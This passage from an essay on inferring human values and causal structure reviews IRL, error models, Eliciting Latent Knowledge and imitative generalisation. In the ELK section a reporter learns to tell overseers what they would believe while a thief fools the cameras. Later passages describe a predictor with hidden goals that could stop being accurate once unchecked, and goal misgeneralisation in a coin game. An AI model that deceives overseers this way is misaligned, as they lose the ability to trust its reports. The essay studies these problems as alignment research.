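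The failure comes from combinations of spurious features. For example, a scanner might leave two marks on its images. At hospital A, the first mark predicts pneumonia well and the second predicts it poorly, while at hospital B the reverse is true. A suitable combination of the two is equally reliable at both hospitals, so it satisfies IRM's condition, and using it lowers the training error. Data from a third hospital would probably show that the combination's reliability varies. But an image may contain thousands of spurious features, and few datasets come from thousands of distinct environments.

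Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear predictors is more discouraging. They show that a predictor can come very close to satisfying the penalised objective and still depend on the spurious features once the inputs differ enough from those in training. The method's guarantee therefore fails under the large shifts that people wanted it to handle.

### Finding the variables as well as the arrows

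*Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover both the underlying variables and their causal relations from raw data. In an image of a room, the underlying variables might be the position of the lamp and the size of the table. A natural first step is to look for a *disentangled* representation, in which each number corresponds to one underlying variable.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a learner cannot recover the independent factors behind its data from unlabelled data alone. There are infinitely many ways to mix any two or more independent factors into new variables that are also independent and produce exactly the same data.

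For example, suppose brightness b and size s are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then u = (b + s)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. A model that builds images from u and v can match the data as well as one that uses b and s, but changing u alone changes both the brightness and the size.

The theorem does not rule out that real data and training methods happen to favour the natural factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They found that the random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the successful models without using labels.

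Extra information can rule out the mixtures. Suppose the variance of brightness is four times as large in a second environment, while size is unchanged. Then u and v have a correlation of 0.6 there, so they are not independent factors. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. In one standard case, where the means and variances of n factors change between environments, 2n + 1 suitably different environments (21 for ten factors) are enough to recover the factors, up to their order and the scale on which each is measured. The theorem also requires the factors to be independent within each environment, which excludes factors that cause one another. Recovering those takes further assumptions or interventions on the factors themselves.

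### Choosing what should stay the same

IRM's condition is only right for some structures. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three cases, each with its own test of whether a representation is sound:

- The answer produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Among cases with the same answer, the representation should have the same distribution in every environment.
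- The features produce the answer, and hidden factors act through the features. The answer should depend on the representation in the same way everywhere, which is IRM's condition.
- A hidden factor influences both the answer and some of the features, as the unrecorded severity of an illness might. The representation should have the same distribution in every environment, whatever the answer.

Behnam and Wang's method tries to infer which condition to enforce, because enforcing the wrong one can remove information the predictor needs. During training, it measures how badly the current representation violates each condition and gives the most weight to the one it violates least. The reasoning is that a learner can satisfy the correct condition and still predict well, but can satisfy an incorrect one only by discarding useful information. The method requires environments that differ in several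 respects, because a condition will look satisfied if the environments don't differ in a way that could violate it.

On artificial data from the three structures, the method picked the right one in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples. On simulated data based on published causal networks, where only two of the three structures could occur, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

Identifying the structure did not guarantee good predictions. On a standard test with coloured digits, the method identified the structure in 92% of runs, but its accuracy on the two-class task was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would give. The other methods did worse, including one that enforced the correct condition from the start. Behnam and Wang also set the strength of the penalty using accuracy in the test environment, which is impossible before encountering that environment.

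A more basic limit is that the method chooses among only three candidate structures. When Behnam and Wang simulated features and answers that influenced each other equally, none of the three was right. The method split its weights almost evenly between two of them, which was a useful warning, but it chose the same wrong structure in all five runs. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, none of the conditions held exactly, and the selected structure changed depending on which style they left out of training. They therefore describe the choice there as the closest of the three, not the true structure.

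### What a network learned from orbits

Most neural networks are trained without any of these methods. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined what such a network learns about planetary motion, where the true mechanism is well known. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to problems other than orbits. The paper examined whether a network trained to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, would learn Newton's mechanics.

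One study simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. A 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned to predict the next position. On systems outside its training data, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on new tasks that are easy for anyone who knows the mechanics. In one, it received 1% of the true gravitational forces on the planets of our solar system and had to predict the rest, which it did poorly. The task was feasible, because a very simple method did well with the same 1% when it also had the true masses, positions and velocities.

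Vafa and colleagues also trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model with access to the true state. They conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb specific to each task. The formulas may also have varied only because the predictions were too erratic for any formula to fit well, but either way the network wasn't using Newton's law.

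Richens and Everitt cited a network with an internal representation of the board in the game Othello, but results from Vafa and colleagues qualify that evidence. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board were the same as on the real board. It seems to have learned only as much about the board as predicting legal moves requires. Earlier training on Othello also did not make a transformer better at treating identical positions alike in new tasks. It scored 0.70 with that training and 0.71 without it, where 1 is perfect.

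### Objections to the orbit experiment

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, yet the force depends on that mass, so the orbits may not have contained enough information to determine the force. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two force readings from each test system in the extra training, which is enough to work out any constant factor. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search again produced an incorrect formula, m₁/eʳ.

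In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentator objects to the term "foundation model", which normally means a large model trained on a great variety of data. The objection is fair about the result's scope, since a network trained only on orbits can't show what a language model trained on physics textbooks has learned. It can still show that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee the right mechanism.

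*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed reply and attributes the failure to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned which bins were neighbours only roughly, and that a circular orbit appeared in its internal representation as a fuzzy cloud of points. Without reliable distances, the network couldn't work out a force that depends on them.

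Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding some noise to the past positions during training prevented this. The networks predicted better than those trained on bins, but they still didn't learn to predict from forces. A network given the past 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9).

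So a transformer can represent the force, and the failure that Vafa and colleagues reported is not a fixed limit of the architecture. But the networks with the longer memory, which represented the ellipse, predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore have favoured Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force.

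Liu and colleagues also supplied an important part of the answer by limiting the network's memory to two positions, because they knew that Newton's equations need only two. Two positions were enough only because the sun in their simulations always had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, that mass varied by a factor of ten, and two positions are not enough to predict the next one without knowing it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method of reading a network's internal representation requires knowing in advance what to look for. The method can show that information about the force is present, but not that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would predict much better in situations unlike its training data.

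### When the simpler explanation wins

The preference for simplicity that *You Are What You Eat* describes may explain some of these failures. The theory gives a formula for how long a simple, slightly inaccurate solution stays ahead of an accurate, more complex one. Let g be the extra error per example of the simple solution and k the extra complexity of the accurate one, on a scale that the theory defines. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

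k log n − g n

The simple solution is therefore more probable as long as n/log n is below k/g. If k is 10 and g is 0.001, it remains more probable until about 117,000 examples. If g is ten times smaller, that rises to about 1.4 million. This makes the 99-day example more worrying, because a wrong structure that reduces accuracy only slightly can remain more probable even after a great deal of data. If it doesn't reduce accuracy at all, g is zero, and further data only increase the simpler structure's advantage.

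The formula describes Bayesian inference with large n and leaves out smaller terms, while real networks learn by gradual adjustment. *You Are What You Eat* cites an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) as evidence that they behave similarly. Small transformers first moved towards a simpler solution, which generalised, and later settled on a more complex one, which had memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity thus helps when the true structure is the simpler candidate, as Newton's law arguably is when the alternative is a separate rule for every kind of orbit. It does harm when the truth is complicated and a shortcut is nearly as accurate, which *You Are What You Eat* predicts will be common with human values.

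### When better prediction does help

The most favourable evidence for prediction comes from medical statistics. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, estimated the average effect of a treatment in simulated data. Patients who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly is misleading. Statisticians correct for this by predicting both how likely each patient was to receive the treatment and how the patient would fare with and without it. The study used methods that give the right answer in large samples if either prediction is accurate.

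In tests on simulated patient data, TabPFN, a strong predictor, gave better causal estimates than standard statistical models. TabPFN is a network that has already trained on millions of artificial tables generated from random causal structures. In a difficult simulation, where the analyst saw only distorted versions of the four variables that mattered, its estimate was off by 6% on average with 1,200 patients. The best conventional method was off by 12% and ordinary regression by 30%. TabPFN also did best overall in 2,200 simulated datasets based on real records of pregnancies, with an average error of 0.8% against 1.6% for the next best method.

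Accurate predictions could still mislead. When TabPFN predicted treatment for the same patients whose data it had been given, it separated the treated from the untreated almost perfectly, although treatment was only weakly predictable. It had memorised who was treated, and its estimates of the true probabilities of treatment were the worst of any method. Making each prediction from other patients' data corrected this. A common check, which compares the treated and untreated groups after adjustment, also failed in the difficult simulation. After adjustment by ordinary regression, the groups looked similar on the distorted variables an analyst could see, but they still differed on the original variables, and the estimated effect was badly wrong.

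Weckstein and colleagues had also guaranteed that the effect was identifiable. Every variable that influenced both treatment and outcome was in the table, at least in distorted form, and the analyst knew which column was the treatment and which the outcome. Under those conditions, estimating the effect well depends largely on predicting well. If the table had left out an important common cause, better predictions would generally have made the estimate more precise without removing the bias from the missing variable.

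## Modelling how human behaviour relates to human values

Weckstein and colleagues could trust better predictions because their tables contained every variable that mattered. But no table contains human values themselves. Tables can only record people's choices and statements, which reflect both their values and their mistakes.

A system that only has to match its teachers can ignore the difference between their behaviour and their values. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for a viral infection, which antibiotics can't cure, an assistant that copies the doctor will prescribe them too. The prescription alone doesn't show whether the doctor wanted the patient to recover and was wrong about the drug, or wanted the patient to have antibiotics for their own sake. To do better than the doctor, the assistant has to work out that the first explanation is right.

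### Inferring values from actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, is the main formal approach to this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function R, which scores what happens, and learns which actions earn the most reward. IRL starts from a record of somebody's actions and estimates the reward function behind them. If the person took actions a_1, …, a_n in situations s_1, …, s_n, the Bayesian form is

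P(R | s_1, a_1, …, s_n, a_n) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(R) is the prior probability that the person has the reward function R. The last factor is the probability that a person with those values would take action a_i in situation s_i. This is the error model, and somebody has to supply it. A common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

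Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If Q is 1 higher for one of two actions, the person picks that action 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

This allows for random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. One of Steinhardt and Evans's examples is a person who walks to a café that has already closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner initially assigns equal probability to the person wanting coffee and wanting a walk. Someone who wants a walk would take this route 30% of the time, and someone who wants coffee and knows the café is closed would take it 2% of the time. A learner that assumes everyone knows the opening hours will assign a 94% probability to the person wanting a walk. If the learner instead assumes that someone who wants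 coffee has an even chance of not knowing the hours, and would go 90% of the time if they didn't know, that probability falls to 39%, even though the observation and the prior over values are the same.

Some assumptions enter even earlier, when someone decides what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of a pilot reflexively hitting an attacker back. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on the mental processes that preceded it, which no recording shows.

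### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans tested the effect of a wrong error model on a simulated person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has an immediate utility of −1, or relax, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She puts the task off until the last day and then does it. The learner is given the immediate utility of working and has to infer R.

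A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only adds to the penalty. Under a model in which she is rational apart from random slips, each day of relaxing is therefore evidence that R is less than 1. After six days, this model gave a very high probability that Alice didn't care about the task. When she did it on the last day, the estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value, because the model could fit the whole sequence only if Alice acted very randomly, and random actions reveal little about values.

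Steinhardt and Evans's other model also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give far too much weight to the immediate present. In a common version, a cost or reward t days away counts for only 1/(1 + kt) of its full size. If k is 1, working today costs Alice 1, while working tomorrow seems to cost only 0.5. If her reward arrives on a fixed date, postponing looks better every day until the last, when she can no longer postpone. Suppose the reward is 5 and arrives two days after the deadline. On the last day it feels like 1.67, which is more than the cost of working, so she works. This model never became confident that Alice didn't care.

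The simpler model made its worst error while Alice still had time to finish. An assistant using it on day six might have removed the paper from her calendar. The better model avoided this error because its designers had included the kind of mistake Alice makes among the possibilities it considers, but people make many other kinds.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that could explain the behaviour only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

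### The easy goal inference problem

More data would correct some of these errors. To find out what would remain, Christiano poses the *easy goal inference problem*. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. From that table, it has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers the problem wide open, even for a simulated person making simple decisions in a toy world.

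Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts the person perfectly. A system that acts on a perfect prediction of the person will do exactly what the person would do, including the mistakes. To do better, it needs an error model that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" and not an afterthought.

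He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains. A person driving from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and a little random noise accounts for the rest. He doubts that such models work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have wide-ranging consequences and no simple account of people's errors is even roughly right. He expects a full account of human imperfections to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

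There may also be no correct answer to what the human brain is optimising. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. Cognitive science might eventually show that the question was badly defined. This would be a problem for the whole structural approach, which assumes that the data-generating process contains something corresponding to values.

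### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a mathematical result. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's abilities and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, π, which states what the person does in every situation:

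p(R) = π

The observer knows π perfectly and has to recover p and R. As a small example, suppose a person always chooses cake when ordering for today and fruit when ordering for next week. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | What the person values | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the option with the higher reward | Cake today, fruit next week | Cake today, fruit next week |
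| Always picks the option with the lower reward | Fruit today, cake next week | Fruit today, cake next week |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything |
| Picks the higher reward, but gives in to cake that is close at hand | Fruit at all times | Fruit at all times |

All four accounts predict every choice correctly, though most people would find the last one the most plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy if the planner is unrestricted. They also adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

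IRL has a milder form of ambiguity even when the planner is known, since different reward functions can lead to the same best actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes in its survey of earlier work that observing the person in several environments can reduce this ambiguity. Using several environments can't generally remove the ambiguity between planner and reward, because a perverse planner can fit the behaviour in all of them.

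When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs a fitting pair can output the policy too with a little extra code that applies the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the first three accounts in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are all close to this minimum and a preference for simplicity can't rule them out.

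A learner that favours simple explanations can't even tell whether a person wants something or its opposite. Given any pair of planner and reward function, one can reverse the reward function and make the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. For example, if a person wants to be healthy and usually acts sensibly, an almost equally simple account is that they want to be ill and nearly always fail.

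These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They have no proof of this, but they argue that a sensible account needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's errors would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle which choices are irrational, and people disagree about this with one another and sometimes with themselves.

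Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Nobody can deduce these from behaviour alone. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, because people constantly judge one another's aims and errors and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions. Asking people about their mistakes would help only if the learner also assumed something about when their answers are reliable, because answering is itself behaviour.

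### How accurate the error model has to be

Some assumptions are unavoidable, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Experiments on real people can't easily measure this, because nobody has an independent record of their true values to compare with the learner's estimates. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people with known reward functions and various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Their simplest worlds had ten situations and two actions, and the learner had to choose among 64 possible reward functions.

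When the learner treated a systematically biased person as noisy, its estimates of their values could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. When the learner had an exact model of the bias, almost every kind of irrational person could reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver stuck behind a slower car. A driver who plans well may stay in lane whether or not they value speed, so the behaviour reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they value speed and stays in lane if they don't.

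They also found that a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength could still do better than one that assumed random mistakes. This is encouraging, because researchers are much more likely to know that people procrastinate than exactly how much each person does.

The theoretical results are less encouraging. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors in the assumed model still let a learner with unlimited data reach the right conclusions. They count a conclusion as right if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

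| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of β |

A third common model assumes that people also value keeping their actions unpredictable. It gives the right ranking only if its sole error is in how much weight people put on unpredictability. None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which measures how much less people value later rewards, or to wrong assumptions about the effects of the person's actions. Alice's delays violate the condition for Boltzmann rationality because she most often took an action that was not the best for her.

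The 2023 analysis counts any difference in the best policies, however small, as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount rate can cause an error of at least 0.5, at which the inferred and true reward functions have almost nothing in common.

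Suppose the learner assumes that people value a reward or penalty one step away at 90% of its size. A reward of 900 for arriving home and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving one step later would then cancel out, because the penalty counts as 900 on arrival. The learner therefore can't tell whether a person's reward function contains these two terms. But if the true figure is 91%, the penalty counts as 910 on arrival, and the two terms add up to a net penalty of 10 for going home. If everything else the person cares about is worth about 1, this net penalty dominates the inferred values.

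A sensible prior might rule out such strange pairs of huge rewards and charges. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function. They also analyse the worst case, where a model fails if there is even one bad pair of reward functions. Chan and colleagues averaged over many reward functions, so the two sets of results are compatible. A roughly correct error model may usually work well, but it isn't guaranteed to.

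Even the correct error model may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when a person discounts hyperbolically, as Alice did, IRL generally can't infer enough about their reward function to identify the best policy for it.

### Learning the biases from data

If people can't write an adequate error model, perhaps a neural network could learn one. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated people moving around a grid to reach places of different value. Some discounted hyperbolically, some misjudged risks, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network designed to imitate planning to predict a person's actions from a map and a reward function. They could then infer a person's reward function by adjusting it until the predicted actions matched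 the observed ones.

Shah and colleagues had to make two assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because a person who always seeks the lowest reward also plans consistently. They tried two versions of the second assumption. In one, the learner knew the person's true rewards in some tasks, learned the person's biases from those tasks and applied them to the rest. In the other, the learner started from the assumption that people are close to optimal.

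Learning the biases could give better estimates of reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. A learner with an exact planner and a slightly wrong assumption of rationality did better overall. Shah and colleagues recommended combining data with known facts about human biases, at least for the foreseeable future.

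The inaccurate planner may be a temporary problem, since neural networks have improved greatly since 2019. The assumptions are harder to do without. Researchers can know a person's rewards in a game with points, but not in the choice of a career or a government policy. Shah and colleagues also warn that people may have different biases in different tasks, so biases learned from games may not apply elsewhere.

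### The same problem for facts

Human answers to factual questions also combine the truth with people's errors about it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) describe the resulting problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and to do so it has learned a lot about what happens inside. People want to train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

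- A *direct translator* finds what the system has learned about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people judge the situation correctly. They disagree if a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would answer that it is safe. If people can't detect the trick, they can't include the correct answer in the training data.

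The training data may fit the human simulator better than the direct translator. Suppose that 1% of the training answers are wrong because people made predictable mistakes. The human simulator can match every answer, while the direct translator matches only 99%. The danger is the same as in the example of the person who does a boring task for 99 days, except that here the wrong structure fits the data better than the right one. Removing the mistakes would only make the two fit equally well, and people can remove only the mistakes they notice.

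Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to make training favour the direct translator, including penalties for complicated reporters and for slow ones. For each, they describe a possible situation in which training would still favour the human simulator. For example, the direct translator could be more complicated than the human simulator if the AI system represents the world very differently from people. These are worst cases, and real networks might be easier to read, but the three researchers found no method that they expected to work in every case.

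### Recovering goals from failed plans

People often infer one another's aims from mistakes, which suggests that a fairly simple error model could be enough. Tan, Mann and colleagues provide the best evidence here for this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They model a person as a planner who searches for a plan up to a random limit, carries out the most promising partial plan and then thinks again. Mistakes come from stopping the search too early, so a plan can fail even though the person consistently wants the goal.

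In one test, a player moves through a maze of locked doors to reach one of three gems. Each key works only once. The player uses the first key on the nearest door to the blue gem and gets stuck, because reaching the gem required collecting two other keys first. The method still concludes that the player wanted the blue gem. In another case, the player turns back for a forgotten key. The method then switches to the right gem, while a method based on Boltzmann rationality continues to favour the wrong one, because Boltzmann rationality treats undoing one's own steps as a fairly likely mistake.

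Tan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the player's goal at various points in ten such recordings. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann method's. The new method also inferred goals from plans made by real people, although only five took part. Three-quarters of the way through each recording, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of the maze recordings and 73% of those from a puzzle with lettered blocks.

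By that stage, a version of the Boltzmann method ranked the true goal first slightly more often than the new method in all four test domains. But that version had seen the full recordings in advance, so it could concentrate its computation on the relevant situations. The new method did not need to see the recordings in advance, and it gave the true goal a higher probability in three of the four domains.

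These experiments show that a structural error model can work when its normative assumption is right. Here, the assumption was that people try to reach their goals and fail through lack of planning. The learner also had a list of 3 to 20 possible goals that included the true one. Tan and colleagues name this as a limitation, since the goals people pursue are practically unlimited. Nobody has a comparable list of what people might value in a city plan, and people's errors about such plans come from false beliefs and manipulation as well as impatience.

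### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

A more recent challenge comes from models that predict people very well with almost no built-in psychology. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did in almost every experiment where the two were compared. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

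The cognitive models are structural models like those Tan and colleagues used, with separate parts for memory, learning and preference. A general network trained on enough data predicted people's behaviour better than these models did, which is a serious challenge to the view that predicting people requires a hand-built theory of them.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts human behaviour by using the same processes as people. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, where people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices well in some of these tasks, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices rather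 than on understanding the task.

Even if the critics were wrong, however, Centaur would not solve the problem of inferring human values. A perfect version would supply only the table of behaviour that Christiano's easy problem takes for granted, and the values would still have to be inferred from it. Centaur may still be useful for finding structure. Binz and colleagues improved an existing cognitive model by looking for choices that Centaur predicted and the model did not. Many psychology experiments also pay participants for points, so researchers know roughly what the participants were trying to achieve. Such data could help to train an error model as Shah and colleagues proposed, though only for the kinds of mistake that people make in laboratory tasks.

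### Whether language models already understand values

Some people argue that language models have already largely solved the problem. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, points out that GPT-4 could judge everyday moral situations about as well as most people. If a system can tell good outcomes from bad ones when asked, perhaps nobody needs to infer values from behaviour.

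This argument is a serious objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. People's shared normative assumptions appear throughout the text that language models learn from. Novels, advice columns and court judgements contain many explanations of what somebody wanted and where they went wrong. A language model that reads about Alice's nine days will readily suggest that she was procrastinating, rather than that she secretly hates finishing papers and failed to avoid it.

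But text records only the mistakes that people have noticed. A model that answers moral questions well may have learned what people value (the direct translator), or it may have learned what a thoughtful person would say (the human simulator). Everyday moral questions don't distinguish the two. They give different answers when a thoughtful person would be wrong, for example about a plan whose harmful consequences are too complicated for anyone to see.

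Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, and others gave Barnett a different reply: they had always expected a capable AI system to understand human values, and the hard part was getting it to act on them. A con artist can understand a victim's wishes very well without acting on them. Similarly, a system that knows human values can answer questions about them, but its actions depend on the goals it acquired in training.

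Those goals can be wrong even when the reward in training was right. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained a system on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the system still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the training data couldn't distinguish the intended goal from the other.

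An explicit structural model might help with this part of the problem. If a separate component represented people's values correctly, designers could build a planner that scores plans with it, instead of relying on training to produce the right goal. In an ordinary network, they would first have to find where it represents values and then make its actions depend on that representation. An explicit model would help only as far as the component is accurate, and a planner that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the cases where the error model is wrong.

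## Using human judgement to choose among explanations

When several explanations fit the data, the choice between them has to depend on something else. In ordinary training, it depends on the network's prior, which nobody designed for the purpose. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes that people make the choice instead. A computer would still search for explanations that fit the data, but people would also have to find them plausible. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, and most people now call it imitative generalisation.

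### The preference built into a neural network

Christiano notes that a network's prior may favour the smallest weights that fit the data, or the weights that training finds most easily. Neither property is a good reason to believe an explanation. A person who had learned from the same data would favour explanations that agree with the rest of what they know.

A poor prior does little harm if the learner keeps seeing the correct answers. Suppose a Bayesian learner's prior gives the right explanation a probability of one in a million. However many predictions it makes, its total log score will be at most 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million) worse than that of a learner that knew the right explanation from the start. But this guarantee covers only questions whose answers the learner eventually sees. On other questions, a wrong explanation that fits everything so far can stay more probable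 than the right one forever.

Christiano gives two reasons to treat this as a safety problem. First, a system that pursues something easy to measure needs only the kinds of prediction that networks learn well, while one that serves people's real interests also needs answers nobody can check, so the first system would have an advantage. Second, training might find a predictor with a goal of its own, which predicts well only because that serves the goal and might stop being accurate once nobody could check it. He is unsure how serious either problem is in practice.

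### From one forecaster to a trained network

Let D be a set of questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the past few years, and let D* be a set of new questions about the coming years. The ordinary method fits a network to D and applies it to D*. Christiano builds the alternative from simpler cases.

If both sets are small, a person can study D and then answer D* without any machine learning. If D* is large, people can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn from those answers to predict what they would say about the rest. If D is also too large for anyone to study, people need a summary of its lessons, Z, which is a few pages of background material that they take as given. For forecasting, Z might contain models for extrapolating trends, a few assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities.

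People make two kinds of judgement about a proposed Z. They judge how plausible it is in itself, Prior(Z), and how likely an answer y to a question x would be if Z were true, P(y | x, Z). Nobody can make the second judgement for billions of examples, so a network f learns to imitate it. The search then looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ_{(x, y) in D} log f(y | x, Z)

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without a constant that is the same for every Z. It treats the examples as independent once Z is given, which is why a person never has to think about more than one at a time. The whole procedure has four steps:

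1. People rate candidate texts and answer questions on the assumption that a given text is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search looks for texts with a higher total score. As the candidates change, people supply new judgements, so that the networks keep up with the kind of text they have to assess.
3. People use the best text, Z*, to answer a random sample of questions from D*.
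4. A network learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest of D*.

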